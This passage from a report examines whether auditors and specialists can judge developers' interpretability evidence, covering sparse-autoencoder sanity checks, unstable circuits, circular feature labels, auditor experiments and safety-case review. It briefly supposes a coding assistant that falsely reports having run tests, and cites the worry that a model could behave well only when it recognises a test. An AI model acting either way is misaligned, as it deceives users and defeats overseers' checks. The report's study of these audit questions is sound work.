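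Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, every feature had a random direction that stayed fixed during training. In another, random numbers determined which contexts activated each feature. A third let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The table compares these versions with fully trained autoencoders, and higher scores are better.

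| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests can't certify that features from sparse autoencoders are meaningful. The result doesn't show that the features are meaningless, because the partly random versions still learned a good deal. Training adjusted everything the researchers had not fixed, and in the third version a direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees. The last row poses the biggest problem for an auditor. A successful edit is better evidence than a label, but the auditor also needs to know whether partly random features would have done as well.

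### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

To produce a circuit diagram, researchers measure how much each connection in the model affects the output on each of many inputs, average the results, and keep the connections that score highest. A small change in the inputs can add or remove a connection near the cut-off, even though the diagram makes the circuit look fixed.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the effect of a connection typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. With the fast approximations researchers normally use, the variation was often larger than the average.

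They then drew 100 new sets of inputs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again each time. They compared the circuits in pairs:

overlap = arrows found in both circuits ÷ arrows found in either

The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of 25 arrows each would share about 18. Rewording the prompts or generating new ones gave steadier results, with overlaps of about 0.8. The researchers tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn sets as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 25 arrows each with that overlap would share about 22.

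Changing the researchers' own settings could make a much bigger difference. One task was to complete a sentence with a later year than the one it mentioned. For one small Llama model, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 arrows and another gave one of 10. The two circuits had three arrows in common (an overlap of 0.086). Yet they matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of the inputs. A company could have published either diagram, and an auditor could not have told from its accuracy figure that the other existed.

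Both diagrams might be partly right, because large networks often have several routes to the same output. When researchers remove a component that seemed essential, others can compensate. But the diagram's arrows look like the only explanation of the behaviour, when they may be one of several that fit.

The study covered one family of methods, models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and simple tasks in grammar and number. It also counted every connection in a circuit equally, so a core group of connections could stay the same while the rest changed. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2, which is a poor sign for the much larger models that auditors will review.

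### Features that the search never finds

Suppose a company reports that it searched its model for features related to deception and found none active during a safety test. If the company's list of such features is incomplete or inaccurate, the search could miss deception.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how complete such lists are by building artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. The most common features appeared in about 6% of the samples and the rarest in about three per million. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which sounds respectable. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. An autoencoder can reconstruct most of the data from the common features, so learning the rest improves its reconstruction very little.

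Real models may differ from artificial data, and the experiment did not involve deception. Still, auditors worry most about behaviours that developers expect to be rare, so a search might well miss the features behind them. People then examine only some of the features that the search finds. The autoencoders for one small model had 73,728 features each, far more than anyone would read through, and a keyword search for "deception" would skip a relevant feature labelled "surprise parties".

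### "The model deceived because its deception feature was active"

These problems can combine in a single sentence. In an invented case, a coding assistant tells a user that it has run a program's tests when it has not. The company explains that the model deceived the user because its deception feature was active. Whether this explains anything depends on how the feature got its label.

Suppose the researchers compared six transcripts with false reports of this kind, including the one under review, to six honest transcripts. They looked for a feature that was active in all of the false reports and none of the honest ones, found one, and named it "deception". If we replace the name with its definition, the explanation is that the model deceived because a feature that is active when it deceives was active. The feature was almost certain to be active in the transcript under review, because the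 researchers chose it for being active there.

The match could also be luck. If an unrelated feature has an even chance of being active somewhere in a transcript, the chance that it fits all 12 transcripts is (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. Among 73,728 features, about 18 would fit all 12 by chance. Real features don't behave like coin tosses, so the exact number means little, but searching this many features can still produce matches by chance, as with the salmon.

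A "deception feature" that reliably separates deceptive transcripts from honest ones may still be misnamed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that in philosophy, deception usually means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. People also say false things by mistake, in jokes and in role play, and the feature might respond to any of these. The paper adds that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model and for the concept it supposedly represents. A reader can easily take "the deception feature was active" to mean "the model was deceiving", which is a much larger claim.

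In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, tested the probes and found that they often relied on features that correlated with truth in the training examples but not necessarily elsewhere.

The company could turn its sentence into an informative explanation by running tests that the explanation might fail.

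| Test | What the company would do | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | Fix the label and the cut-off first, then take readings on transcripts that played no part in choosing the feature | The feature is as active in honest mistakes and fiction as in deception |
| Intervention | Suppress the feature and rerun the task many times | False reports are as common as before, or suppressing random features reduces them just as much |
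| Null model | Repeat the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights | The search finds an equally good "deception feature" |

Testing on new cases removes the circularity, because the feature could be inactive in them. A label from an independent source would also remove it. If the researchers had named the feature after seeing it respond to stories about swindlers, its activity during the false report would be a discovery.

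Passing this test doesn't establish a cause, so researchers intervene on the model to do that. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark shifted models' activations along a direction that their probes had associated with truth. The models then treated false statements as true, or true ones as false, depending on which way the activations were shifted. Williams and colleagues cite this as evidence that the models used the information. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because another component may have taken over.

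Comparing a finding with a null model, here a network with random weights, helps show whether the finding depends on anything the model learned. A random network can't deceive anyone, so a "deception feature" found in one must come from the words in the transcripts. Méloux and colleagues developed a test of this kind for probes and found that it removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. They also call it "a very low bar", since a finding can pass the test and still be wrong.

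### What goes missing in prose

Suppose the company does run the intervention. It writes in its technical record that the assistant made false reports in 30% of 200 runs, in 22% when the researchers suppressed the feature, and in 27% on average when they suppressed a random feature instead. In its summary for the auditor, the company writes, "We traced the false report to a deception feature."

The summary leaves out that most of the false reports continued without the feature, and that suppressing random features produced three of the eight percentage points of improvement. The remaining effect is modest, about five points, and might not be statistically reliable with 200 runs. The writer also calls a numbered direction in the model "deception", which the record does not justify. No statement in the summary is plainly false, so the auditor has no particular reason to ask for the record.

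*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each mechanistic technique supports only a limited conclusion, and that these limits don't appear in the technique's output. Experts add them from experience. Even a careful writer who works only from the output, or a language model given the same material, won't find the caveats there.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written prose of this kind helps its readers. The readers were language models, so the study did not measure human judgment and can serve only as an analogy for it.

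The technical output was a small program's forecast of a French household's weekly electricity use, with Shapley scores for the inputs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the output for each of 60 weeks into an explanation of at most 200 words. In earlier work, explanations produced this way had scored more than 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two models then acted as judges in five experiments, making 2,730 judgments in all. In each comparison in the table, the judges saw the inputs and their Shapley scores both with and without the explanation.

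| Task for the judges | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in an experiment that added a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would respond to a changed input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
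| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically reliable. To create the unreliable forecasts, the researchers had altered the records of past consumption, making it look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The scores correctly showed which inputs had produced the wrong forecasts, and the prose faithfully described the scores. But the language models that wrote the prose presented the misleading scores as if they made sense, so the text was reassuring even though the forecasts were bad.

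Even without the prose, the judges did badly at this task, calling 70% of the unreliable forecasts reliable. Adding the prose raised that to 85%. It also made them worse at distinguishing reliable forecasts from unreliable ones, cutting the gap between how often they accepted each from 25 percentage points to about 13.

In the placebo experiment, some judges read an explanation written for a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, about the same as judges with the real explanation or none. Average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and its content didn't matter. The evidence for this is weaker than for the missed errors, because the rise with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance, and in the first experiment adding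 prose to the same data did not reliably raise confidence.

The researchers think people might be affected more strongly, since fluent text tends to persuade them, but nobody has run the study with people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are also well behind current models, which might be better at noticing an odd input and warning the reader about it. An account of a language model's internals would be harder to check than nine facts about electricity use.

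### Putting mechanistic tools in front of lay people

The closest direct evidence on human readers comes from the development of PatchLens, a website that lets people without technical training run two mechanistic experiments on large open models. One, the logit lens, shows which word the model would favour if it had to answer from an early layer. In the other, activation patching, the user copies an internal state from one prompt to another. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If the user copies in a suitable state from the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changes to "Paris", so that state must have carried information about the landmark.

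Before building the site, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who tried the logit lens on their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student gave the model a series of male and female job titles ending with "pilot" and saw "steward" rank highly in the middle layers, though the model's final prediction was probably "copilot". But the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model in general. Others also struggled to get from a single striking case to an experiment that could establish a pattern.

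When asked about such techniques, several students had no opinion or said they trusted the logit lens because of their interactions with the workshop's staff, not because of the technique's output. An auditor who relies on the developer's researchers to explain a finding could be in a similar position. Some students became less confident that they could explain how language models work. They had been the most confident beforehand, so this may have been a healthy correction.

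The main experiment compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. The 61 participants had no formal background in AI, and each used one of the two tools before answering 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.4 correct answers and the other group 8.7. This comparison was inconclusive, since the uncertainty around the difference ran from about 2.8 answers in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.3 in favour of PatchLens. The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 participants wrote their own prompts, compared with one of 29 in the other group.

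The experiment helps to show how hard mechanistic findings are for newcomers to interpret, but it did not measure how credible newcomers find them or whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Participants ran experiments themselves and never had to judge a finding that someone else had supplied, and the researchers did not include false or untested findings for them to catch. The study also had no group without any tool.

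### The dispute over what such findings are worth

Researchers disagree about whether better testing can make mechanistic findings useful for safety. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are sceptical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, nobody would have needed such a large model. They also argue that shortening an explanation first removes the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

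Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, calling the returns on its work "roughly nonexistent". Researchers found a neuron in BERT that responded to a clear pattern in one set of sentences, but the pattern vanished in another set. A team at DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and its account held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 DeepMind's researchers said they were giving the autoencoders lower priority.

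Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and adjust broad patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks has worked on it, so he is not a neutral judge. The disagreement is narrower than it may seem because this approach also depends on evidence from inside the model. They object to explanations built up from small parts, but they think internal evidence can be useful.

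Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist. Biologists find mechanisms in organs as well as in cells, and a mechanistic account of a model can likewise use large components. In their view, an account is mechanistic because it shows how the parts produce the behaviour, and therefore how someone could change it. This answers the complaint about small parts but not the point about rare cases, which the experiment with artificial features has since given some support.

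The practical case for mechanistic evidence is that the alternative is weak. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a model's behaviour and training it on human feedback are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developer's aims, since it could behave well whenever it recognised a test. Evidence from the model's internals might expose this, and could also help developers predict and control what a model does. Although many of them work in the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among its risks, and they present mechanistic work as one method among many.

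The sceptics' examples undermine untested findings more than the field as a whole. The pattern in the BERT neuron failed on new sentences, and the account of the 70-billion-parameter model weakened on a new format. Requiring tests on new cases would have exposed both problems before anyone relied on the results. It would not fix incomplete coverage, because a company can't test a feature it never found.

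If a company says that a certain feature contributed to a certain false report, an auditor can ask it to support the claim with new cases, an intervention and a null model. A company might also search its model's features, find no tendency to deceive, and conclude that the model has none. The auditor has reason to treat this claim differently, because current methods can't support it, however careful the search was.

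## Are auditors and specialists harder to impress?

To treat those two claims differently, an auditor has to know what current methods can support. Few participants in experiments so far had relevant training. Professional reviewers are trained, but their training may not cover this. An experienced auditor is good at questioning the evidence a client supplies, but may know nothing about neural networks. A lawyer or doctor knows the subject a model advises on. A machine-learning engineer knows how models work, but may never have had to question a client's evidence.

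Most of the experiments with auditors involve financial auditors, who check companies' accounts. They are only a stand-in for AI auditors, some of whom do quite different work. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), for example, 71 auditors attacked generative AI systems to find faults. On average, 4.0% of attacks succeeded when the auditors worked alone and 14.2% when AI agents helped them.

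The comparison is closer for an auditor who reads a developer's explanation. Like a financial auditor reviewing a client's estimate, this auditor must judge an interested party's claim using documents and perhaps a specialist's advice. The lead auditor under the Illinois law may well need such advice, because the law doesn't require the lead auditor to have technical expertise.

### A tidy method can sway auditors

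An auditor often has two estimates of an uncertain figure, one from the client and one from a specialist at the audit firm. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 170 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average, had to choose between two such estimates.

The client, an imaginary bank, had set aside money for loans that might not be repaid. The specialist's figures suggested that the bank had set aside too little, overstating its earnings by $28 million. The auditors proposed how much of this overstatement the bank should correct, and a larger correction meant they relied more on the specialist.

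Some auditors received evidence from a group of human specialists, and others received the same evidence from an AI system. The audit firm endorsed both. The bank's method also varied. In one version, its loan officers used their own judgment to value the property behind the loans. In the other, the bank applied market data uniformly to every loan. The uniform method looked more rigorous, but the bank had chosen only the two most favourable of three price indices. Its valuations were the same in both versions.

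| How the bank valued property | Correction with human specialist ($ million) | Correction with AI specialist ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' judgment | 22.13 | 19.94 |
| Uniform market data | 19.81 | 11.20 |

Auditors proposed a correction almost $9 million smaller when the bank's method was uniform and the opposing evidence came from an AI system. When that evidence came from a human specialist, the uniform method reduced the correction by about $2 million, a difference that could be due to chance. Auditors rated the quality of the bank's evidence higher in both cases when its method was uniform, but the method seems to have changed their decision only when they had less faith in the opposing evidence.

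Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than the same advice from a person. The less these auditors believed the AI system, the closer they moved to the client's figure, so the aversion did not make them more careful. The result is also somewhat fragile, because the difference between the two specialists was statistically significant only when the researchers left out 29 auditors who had misremembered the specialist or the bank's method.

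A developer's explanation corresponds to the bank's evidence, not the specialist's. Suppose the company with the frozen-server problem says it extracts features automatically, labels them with a language model and applies one cut-off to every case. Somebody still chose the cut-off and the passages used to label the features, even though this description sounds more objective than "our researchers looked at it and thought the cause was violence".

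Numbers can have a similar effect. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Joe, Vandervelde and Wu showed in 2017 that more quantified information can make auditors more comfortable with a client's estimate, even when the numbers add no new evidence. This is about the closest the auditing research comes to the experiments with irrelevant neuroscience, and the auditors' training did not prevent the effect.

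### Does a fuller memo help auditors judge the merits?

*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested whether a more specific explanation changes how auditors respond. The 98 participants were audit managers with about seven years' experience. The client in the study was an insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims, while the audit firm's specialist estimated $588 million.

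The insurer expected travel to stay 16% below normal as the pandemic eased, while the specialist expected it to stay 10% below. The difference mattered because more driving leads to more accidents. All the auditors read a memo with the specialist's method and forecast, and about half also read a list of reasons for the forecast. For example, use of public transport was still 35% below normal, which put more people in cars, and the number of daily air travellers had risen from about 109,000 to 1.2 million in under a year.

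Commerford and Holman based their prediction on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people think hard about a message only when they have both the motivation and the capacity to do so. Otherwise they rely on simple cues, such as whether an expert wrote it. Commerford and Holman expected auditors to judge a brief memo by who or what produced it, because the memo gives them little to think about. They expected the source of a fuller memo to matter less, because auditors could judge the evidence on its merits.

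| Specialist's memo | Correction with human specialist ($ million) | Correction with AI specialist ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 19.20 | 12.76 |
| With reasons for the forecast | 15.74 | 16.66 |

The averages fit the prediction. With the brief memo, auditors proposed about $6.4 million more when it came from human specialists than when it came from an AI system. With the fuller memo, the gap nearly disappeared because auditors relied more on the AI system and less on the specialists.

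But the evidence that the added reasons caused this is weak. The main planned test gave no weight to the two groups with the fuller memo, so it mainly confirms the gap between the two groups with the brief one. The changes within each column could easily be due to chance. The test of whether the reasons affected the two columns differently was significant only in its one-sided form, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

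A smaller finding from the study also fits the theory poorly. Among auditors who read the fuller memo, those who thought it came from people rated its assumptions as more subjective (5.63 out of 7) than did those who thought it came from the AI system (4.29). The assumptions were identical, so the two ratings should have been about the same if the auditors had been judging only the merits.

The experiment also can't show whether the auditors judged the merits well. Every added reason was relevant and supported the specialist, and there was no correct answer to compare the corrections with. A stricter test would also give some auditors a long memo full of bad reasons and see whether they noticed.

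The theory is consistent with the experiments on irrelevant detail, in which more text made bad explanations more satisfying, because it assumes that people also need the capacity to judge what they read. Most people can't think about frontal-lobe circuits or a feature reading of 8.3 the way anybody can think about whether emptier trains mean fuller roads, so they take the extra detail as one more simple cue that the writer knows a lot.

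If that is right, the same technical appendix could help a reader who understands the method and mislead one who doesn't. No experiment has tested this with interpretability findings. Extra detail can also make readers more critical, as it did in some of the other accounting studies that Commerford and Holman cite. In one, details of a proposal invited criticism and made it less persuasive. In another, auditors were less comfortable with an uncertain estimate when they had more evidence supporting it.

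### Auditors and methods they can't see into

Auditors may also have to rely on a figure without seeing the calculation behind it. In *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, Holmstrom (2021) gave 161 auditors, nearly all seniors, an independent estimate of what a client would spend on warranty claims. Some got the estimate from a spreadsheet that showed the calculation, and others got it from a predictive model that showed only the inputs and the result. The estimate was well above the client's figure, so auditors who relied on it should have thought the client's figure was probably wrong.

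Hiding the calculation made no overall difference. On an 11-point scale, auditors rated the likelihood of an error in the client's accounts at 5.44 with the spreadsheet and 5.46 with the predictive model.

Holmstrom then divided the auditors by how familiar they were with product warranties. The table covers the auditors who did not help choose the inputs.

| Familiarity with warranties | Calculation visible | Calculation hidden |
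|---|---|---|
| More | 5.69 | 4.08 |
| Less | 5.46 | 6.48 |

Auditors who knew something about warranties relied less on the estimate when they couldn't see where it came from. Those who knew little relied on it slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance. Holmstrom suggests that the less knowledgeable auditors may have relied on it blindly because they didn't know what to question. The 4.08 comes from only 12 people, and the pattern appeared only after the main analysis had found nothing, so the pattern is better treated as a hypothesis. It suggests that knowing the subject may matter more than general auditing experience.

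Research that Commerford and Holman cite found that auditors sometimes skim specialists' memos for the conclusion and treat contrary evidence in them as irrelevant. Griffith (2014) found that auditors tend to make specialists' work conform to the view the audit team already held. An AI specialist might write that a feature "partly accounts for" the refusals, and a team that already trusts the developer could drop the word "partly".

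Auditors seem to benefit from knowing how a test was developed. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* summarises research in which auditors who received a full account of how colleagues had developed a data test were more sceptical than those who received little explanation. Auditors who developed the test themselves did better still. An account of a test's development is relevant detail, so this result gives the persuasion theory some support.

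Confidence may matter as well as knowledge. Illinois CPA Society's *Digital Exclusives 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with experienced auditors, who consistently ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. They wrote about the importance of either their weakest or their strongest skills, then assessed a client's aggressive assumption about the value of future income. A specialist warned all of them that the assumption was aggressive, and the warnings differed only in the specialist's reliance on AI.

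*Study* (Moone, 2026) is a University of Illinois news report on what appears to be the same experiment. The main result it reports is that self-affirmation (reminding people of what they are good at) helped auditors use advice supported by AI. The advice reached the same conclusion every time, so any change in how auditors used it must have come from how they felt about themselves or about AI. Someone auditing an AI system who feels unqualified might reject a sound technical finding for the same reason.

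In 1995, Ye and Johnson had ten expert and ten novice auditors evaluate conclusions from a simulated expert system, a program that reasons from human-written rules. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and the most effective kind justified the system's reasoning instead of just listing its steps. But this doesn't show that the auditors could tell a good justification from a bad one, and language models can now write a fluent justification for almost anything.

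### Lawyers in training and an explanation without race

People who know the subject know what a good decision would look like, which most financial auditors in these experiments did not. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed how a misleading explanation can exploit that knowledge. The paper describes its 47 participants as experts in law and criminal justice, but all of them were law students. Sixteen said they knew in depth how bail is decided, and the others said they had some familiarity with the process.

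The students first said which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They most wanted it to consider past jail time and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of them. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

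| What students saw | Race and gender appear | Past jail and missed court dates appear | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The explanation that left out what students disliked and included what they wanted raised trust about 9.8 times. That multiple is imprecise because the groups were tiny: 9.1% is one student in 11, and 88% is probably eight in nine. But the difference in trust between students who saw race in the explanation and those who didn't is too large to put down to chance.

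All three explanations agreed with the model on at least 97% of cases. An explanation can agree this often without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant, such as housing or family circumstances, can partly stand in for it. These explanations had high behavioural faithfulness but low explanatory faithfulness. The researchers had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much.

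The students' legal knowledge protected them when the explanation mentioned race, since almost none of them accepted the model then. When the explanation left race out, they checked it for forbidden facts, found none, and missed the problem. To catch it, they needed knowledge of AI rather than law, because they had to know that an explanation can closely match a model's decisions without using the same facts.

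Lakkaraju and Bastani tested only law students, so we can't tell from their study whether the students were easier or harder to mislead than people without legal training. In a small follow-up, six more students could explore different explanations of the model, including how it treated people of different races, and only one trusted the model.

A more recent experiment suggests that people sometimes avoid explanations when they have a financial reason to. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, with an AI's predictions of who would repay. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An auditor who hopes the developer will hire them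 again could have a similar reason not to ask for an analysis that would cause trouble for the developer.

### Training in AI is not enough on its own

The best-known studies found that even people who work with AI can trust explanations too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more as they used two popular tools to look for common problems in a model. One tool was SHAP, and the other fits a model simple enough that people can see how it works from charts. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

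*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan et al., 2021) compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups placed unwarranted trust in numerical explanations. People without the background tended to see numbers they couldn't follow as a sign of intelligence, while people with it tended to assume the numbers would be useful for diagnosing problems. An AI specialist who sees a table of activations could make the second mistake and trust the table because it might help diagnose a problem, even if nobody has used it that way.

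Both studies predate current language models, and neither tested findings about circuits or features. No study seems to have directly replicated them with such findings. The nearest recent evidence is *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (2025), in which developers struggled to write meaningful explanations of a medical AI product for its users. Writing an explanation is a different task from judging one, but the result gives no reason to assume that people who build AI systems know what a good explanation looks like.

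The neuroscience experts in the 2008 brain-scan experiment were less swayed by irrelevant neuroscience than the students were, probably because they knew what a brain scan can and can't show. That knowledge takes longer to learn than the vocabulary. A data scientist who uses SHAP but can't read its charts may respond more like the students than the experts.

### The expertise that seems to help

The most useful expertise is therefore probably narrow knowledge of how a particular kind of evidence goes wrong, which helps a reader notice when necessary information is missing. This is an inference from separate experiments, because nobody has shown the same interpretability explanations to auditors, subject experts and AI specialists and compared how well each group told good explanations from bad ones.

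Given the frozen-server explanation, an experienced auditor would ask who chose the cut-off of 7, when, and whether the company kept a record of cases that didn't fit. A server administrator would know that the job involves other violent-sounding terms, such as "abort" and "zombie process", and could suggest trying them. An interpretability researcher would know that a convincing label can come from a network with random weights, and would ask for a comparison with such a network.

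The researcher is the hardest of the three to do without. An auditor can learn about server commands in an afternoon, but probably won't ask for a comparison with a random network without knowing that such a test exists. The auditor's habits are still valuable, because a researcher who admires the method may forget to ask whether the company reported every result.

An audit team that hires a researcher may still be swayed by the developer's presentation if someone else signs the report. The lead auditor will probably read the researcher's memo instead of the underlying evidence, and may rely on the researcher's reputation if the memo is brief or skip to the conclusion if it is long. A specialist who isn't impressed by the developer's explanation therefore still has to make the objection clear to a lead auditor who might be impressed by it.

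## Do reviewers of safety arguments find the flaws in them?

Other industries have long had outsiders judge a developer's technical argument. In the United Kingdom, companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms must write safety cases, which a regulator or independent assessor decides whether to accept. This is the closest established practice to an AI audit, because the company wants approval, knows the system better than the reviewer does, and chooses how to present the evidence.

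The evidence on safety cases concerns real documents and working engineers, unlike most of the experiments described so far. But there is little of it, and almost none comes from controlled experiments. It also concerns systems such as aircraft and railways, whose engineers designed the parts and can usually say what each one is for, which nobody can do for a large language model.

### Arguments that have to be compelling

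British regulators adopted safety cases because they were dissatisfied with detailed rules. A government committee in the 1970s found that companies followed such rules without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date almost as soon as they took effect (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). With a safety case, a company identifies the hazards itself, chooses its own controls and argues that they are adequate.

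Many definitions say that a safety argument must be compelling. A 2007 British defence standard, quoted in Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments*, calls for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Reviewers can tell fairly quickly whether an argument persuades them, but checking whether it is valid takes work.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025), drawing on guidance for safety engineers, explains why reviewers may not examine a safety argument closely. They often have to find the argument in a large set of documents, which can lead them to review it superficially and look more at the presentation than the argument. The people who write the argument may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do, which leaves reviewers confused.

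Many companies draw their safety arguments as diagrams to make them easier to follow. In the most common format, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), boxes contain claims, and arrows lead from each claim to the narrower claims that support it, then to evidence such as test reports. An AI company might put "The assistant refuses only harmful requests" at the top, "The violence feature responds only to threats" below it, and a set of test passages at the bottom.

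### What two reviewers found in three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined how common bad reasoning was in three real safety cases. They chose public cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow. The first was for a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, the second was for putting Europe's airspace under a single air traffic organisation, and the third was for a radioactive waste store in a layer of Swiss clay.

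Two of the paper's authors read each case separately and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on which objections were justified. The table gives the agreed fallacies. The numbers of fallacies that both reviewers found can be calculated from the other figures.

| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
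| Aircraft separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The most common fault, with 16 instances, was giving reasons that were irrelevant to the claim. For example, one claim in the aircraft case was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four supporting statements were only that someone had specified various aspects of the training. An AI company would make the same mistake if it argued that a feature label was correct because its researchers had documented the labelling procedure.

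The reviewers recorded no circular reasoning. Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for safety professionals to look out for, drawing partly on general works on argument. The list includes circular arguments, circular definitions and "vacuous explanation". Circularity may be rare in safety cases, or these reviewers may have missed it, as students often did when a technical word hid the repetition.

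Greenwell and colleagues left "style over substance" off their list of fallacies because they classed it as an emotional appeal and assumed that safety arguments don't contain those. The list does include excessive irrelevant material and false precision, so a reviewer using it would still catch some misleading presentation.

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers, and each reviewer missed about two in five. Part of the difference arose because the aircraft case repeated one bad inference many times, and Reviewer B marked every instance while Reviewer A stopped after the first few. But counting that inference once doesn't improve the agreement, because it leaves 31 fallacies, of which 5 were found by both. Both reviewers also objected twice to ambiguous language in the aircraft case, but to different passages.

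The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that one careful reader is enough. It can't show what share of the flaws reviewers usually find, because nobody knew how many there were. Reviewer B found 8 of the 27 fallacies that Reviewer A found, or about 30%. If B found the same share of all the fallacies, the three cases contained nearly 90, and the two reviewers together missed about half. This estimate assumes that every fallacy was equally easy to spot, which is unlikely. To measure the share properly, researchers would need to plant known flaws in the arguments.

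Other features of the study could have raised the count. The reviewers expected fallacies to be common and were looking for them, whereas an ordinary reviewer also has to check the evidence and reach a decision. Two of the three cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues examined only the reasoning, so a fallacy in their count doesn't mean the system was unsafe.

The 11 pages of diagrams contained 43 fallacies, while the 22 pages of text contained only two. Three cases are too few to tell whether diagrams make bad reasoning easier to see than prose does, or whether the waste case was better argued, as both reviewers thought.

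### When everyone expects the system to be safe

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An independent adviser had already endorsed the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, concluded that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

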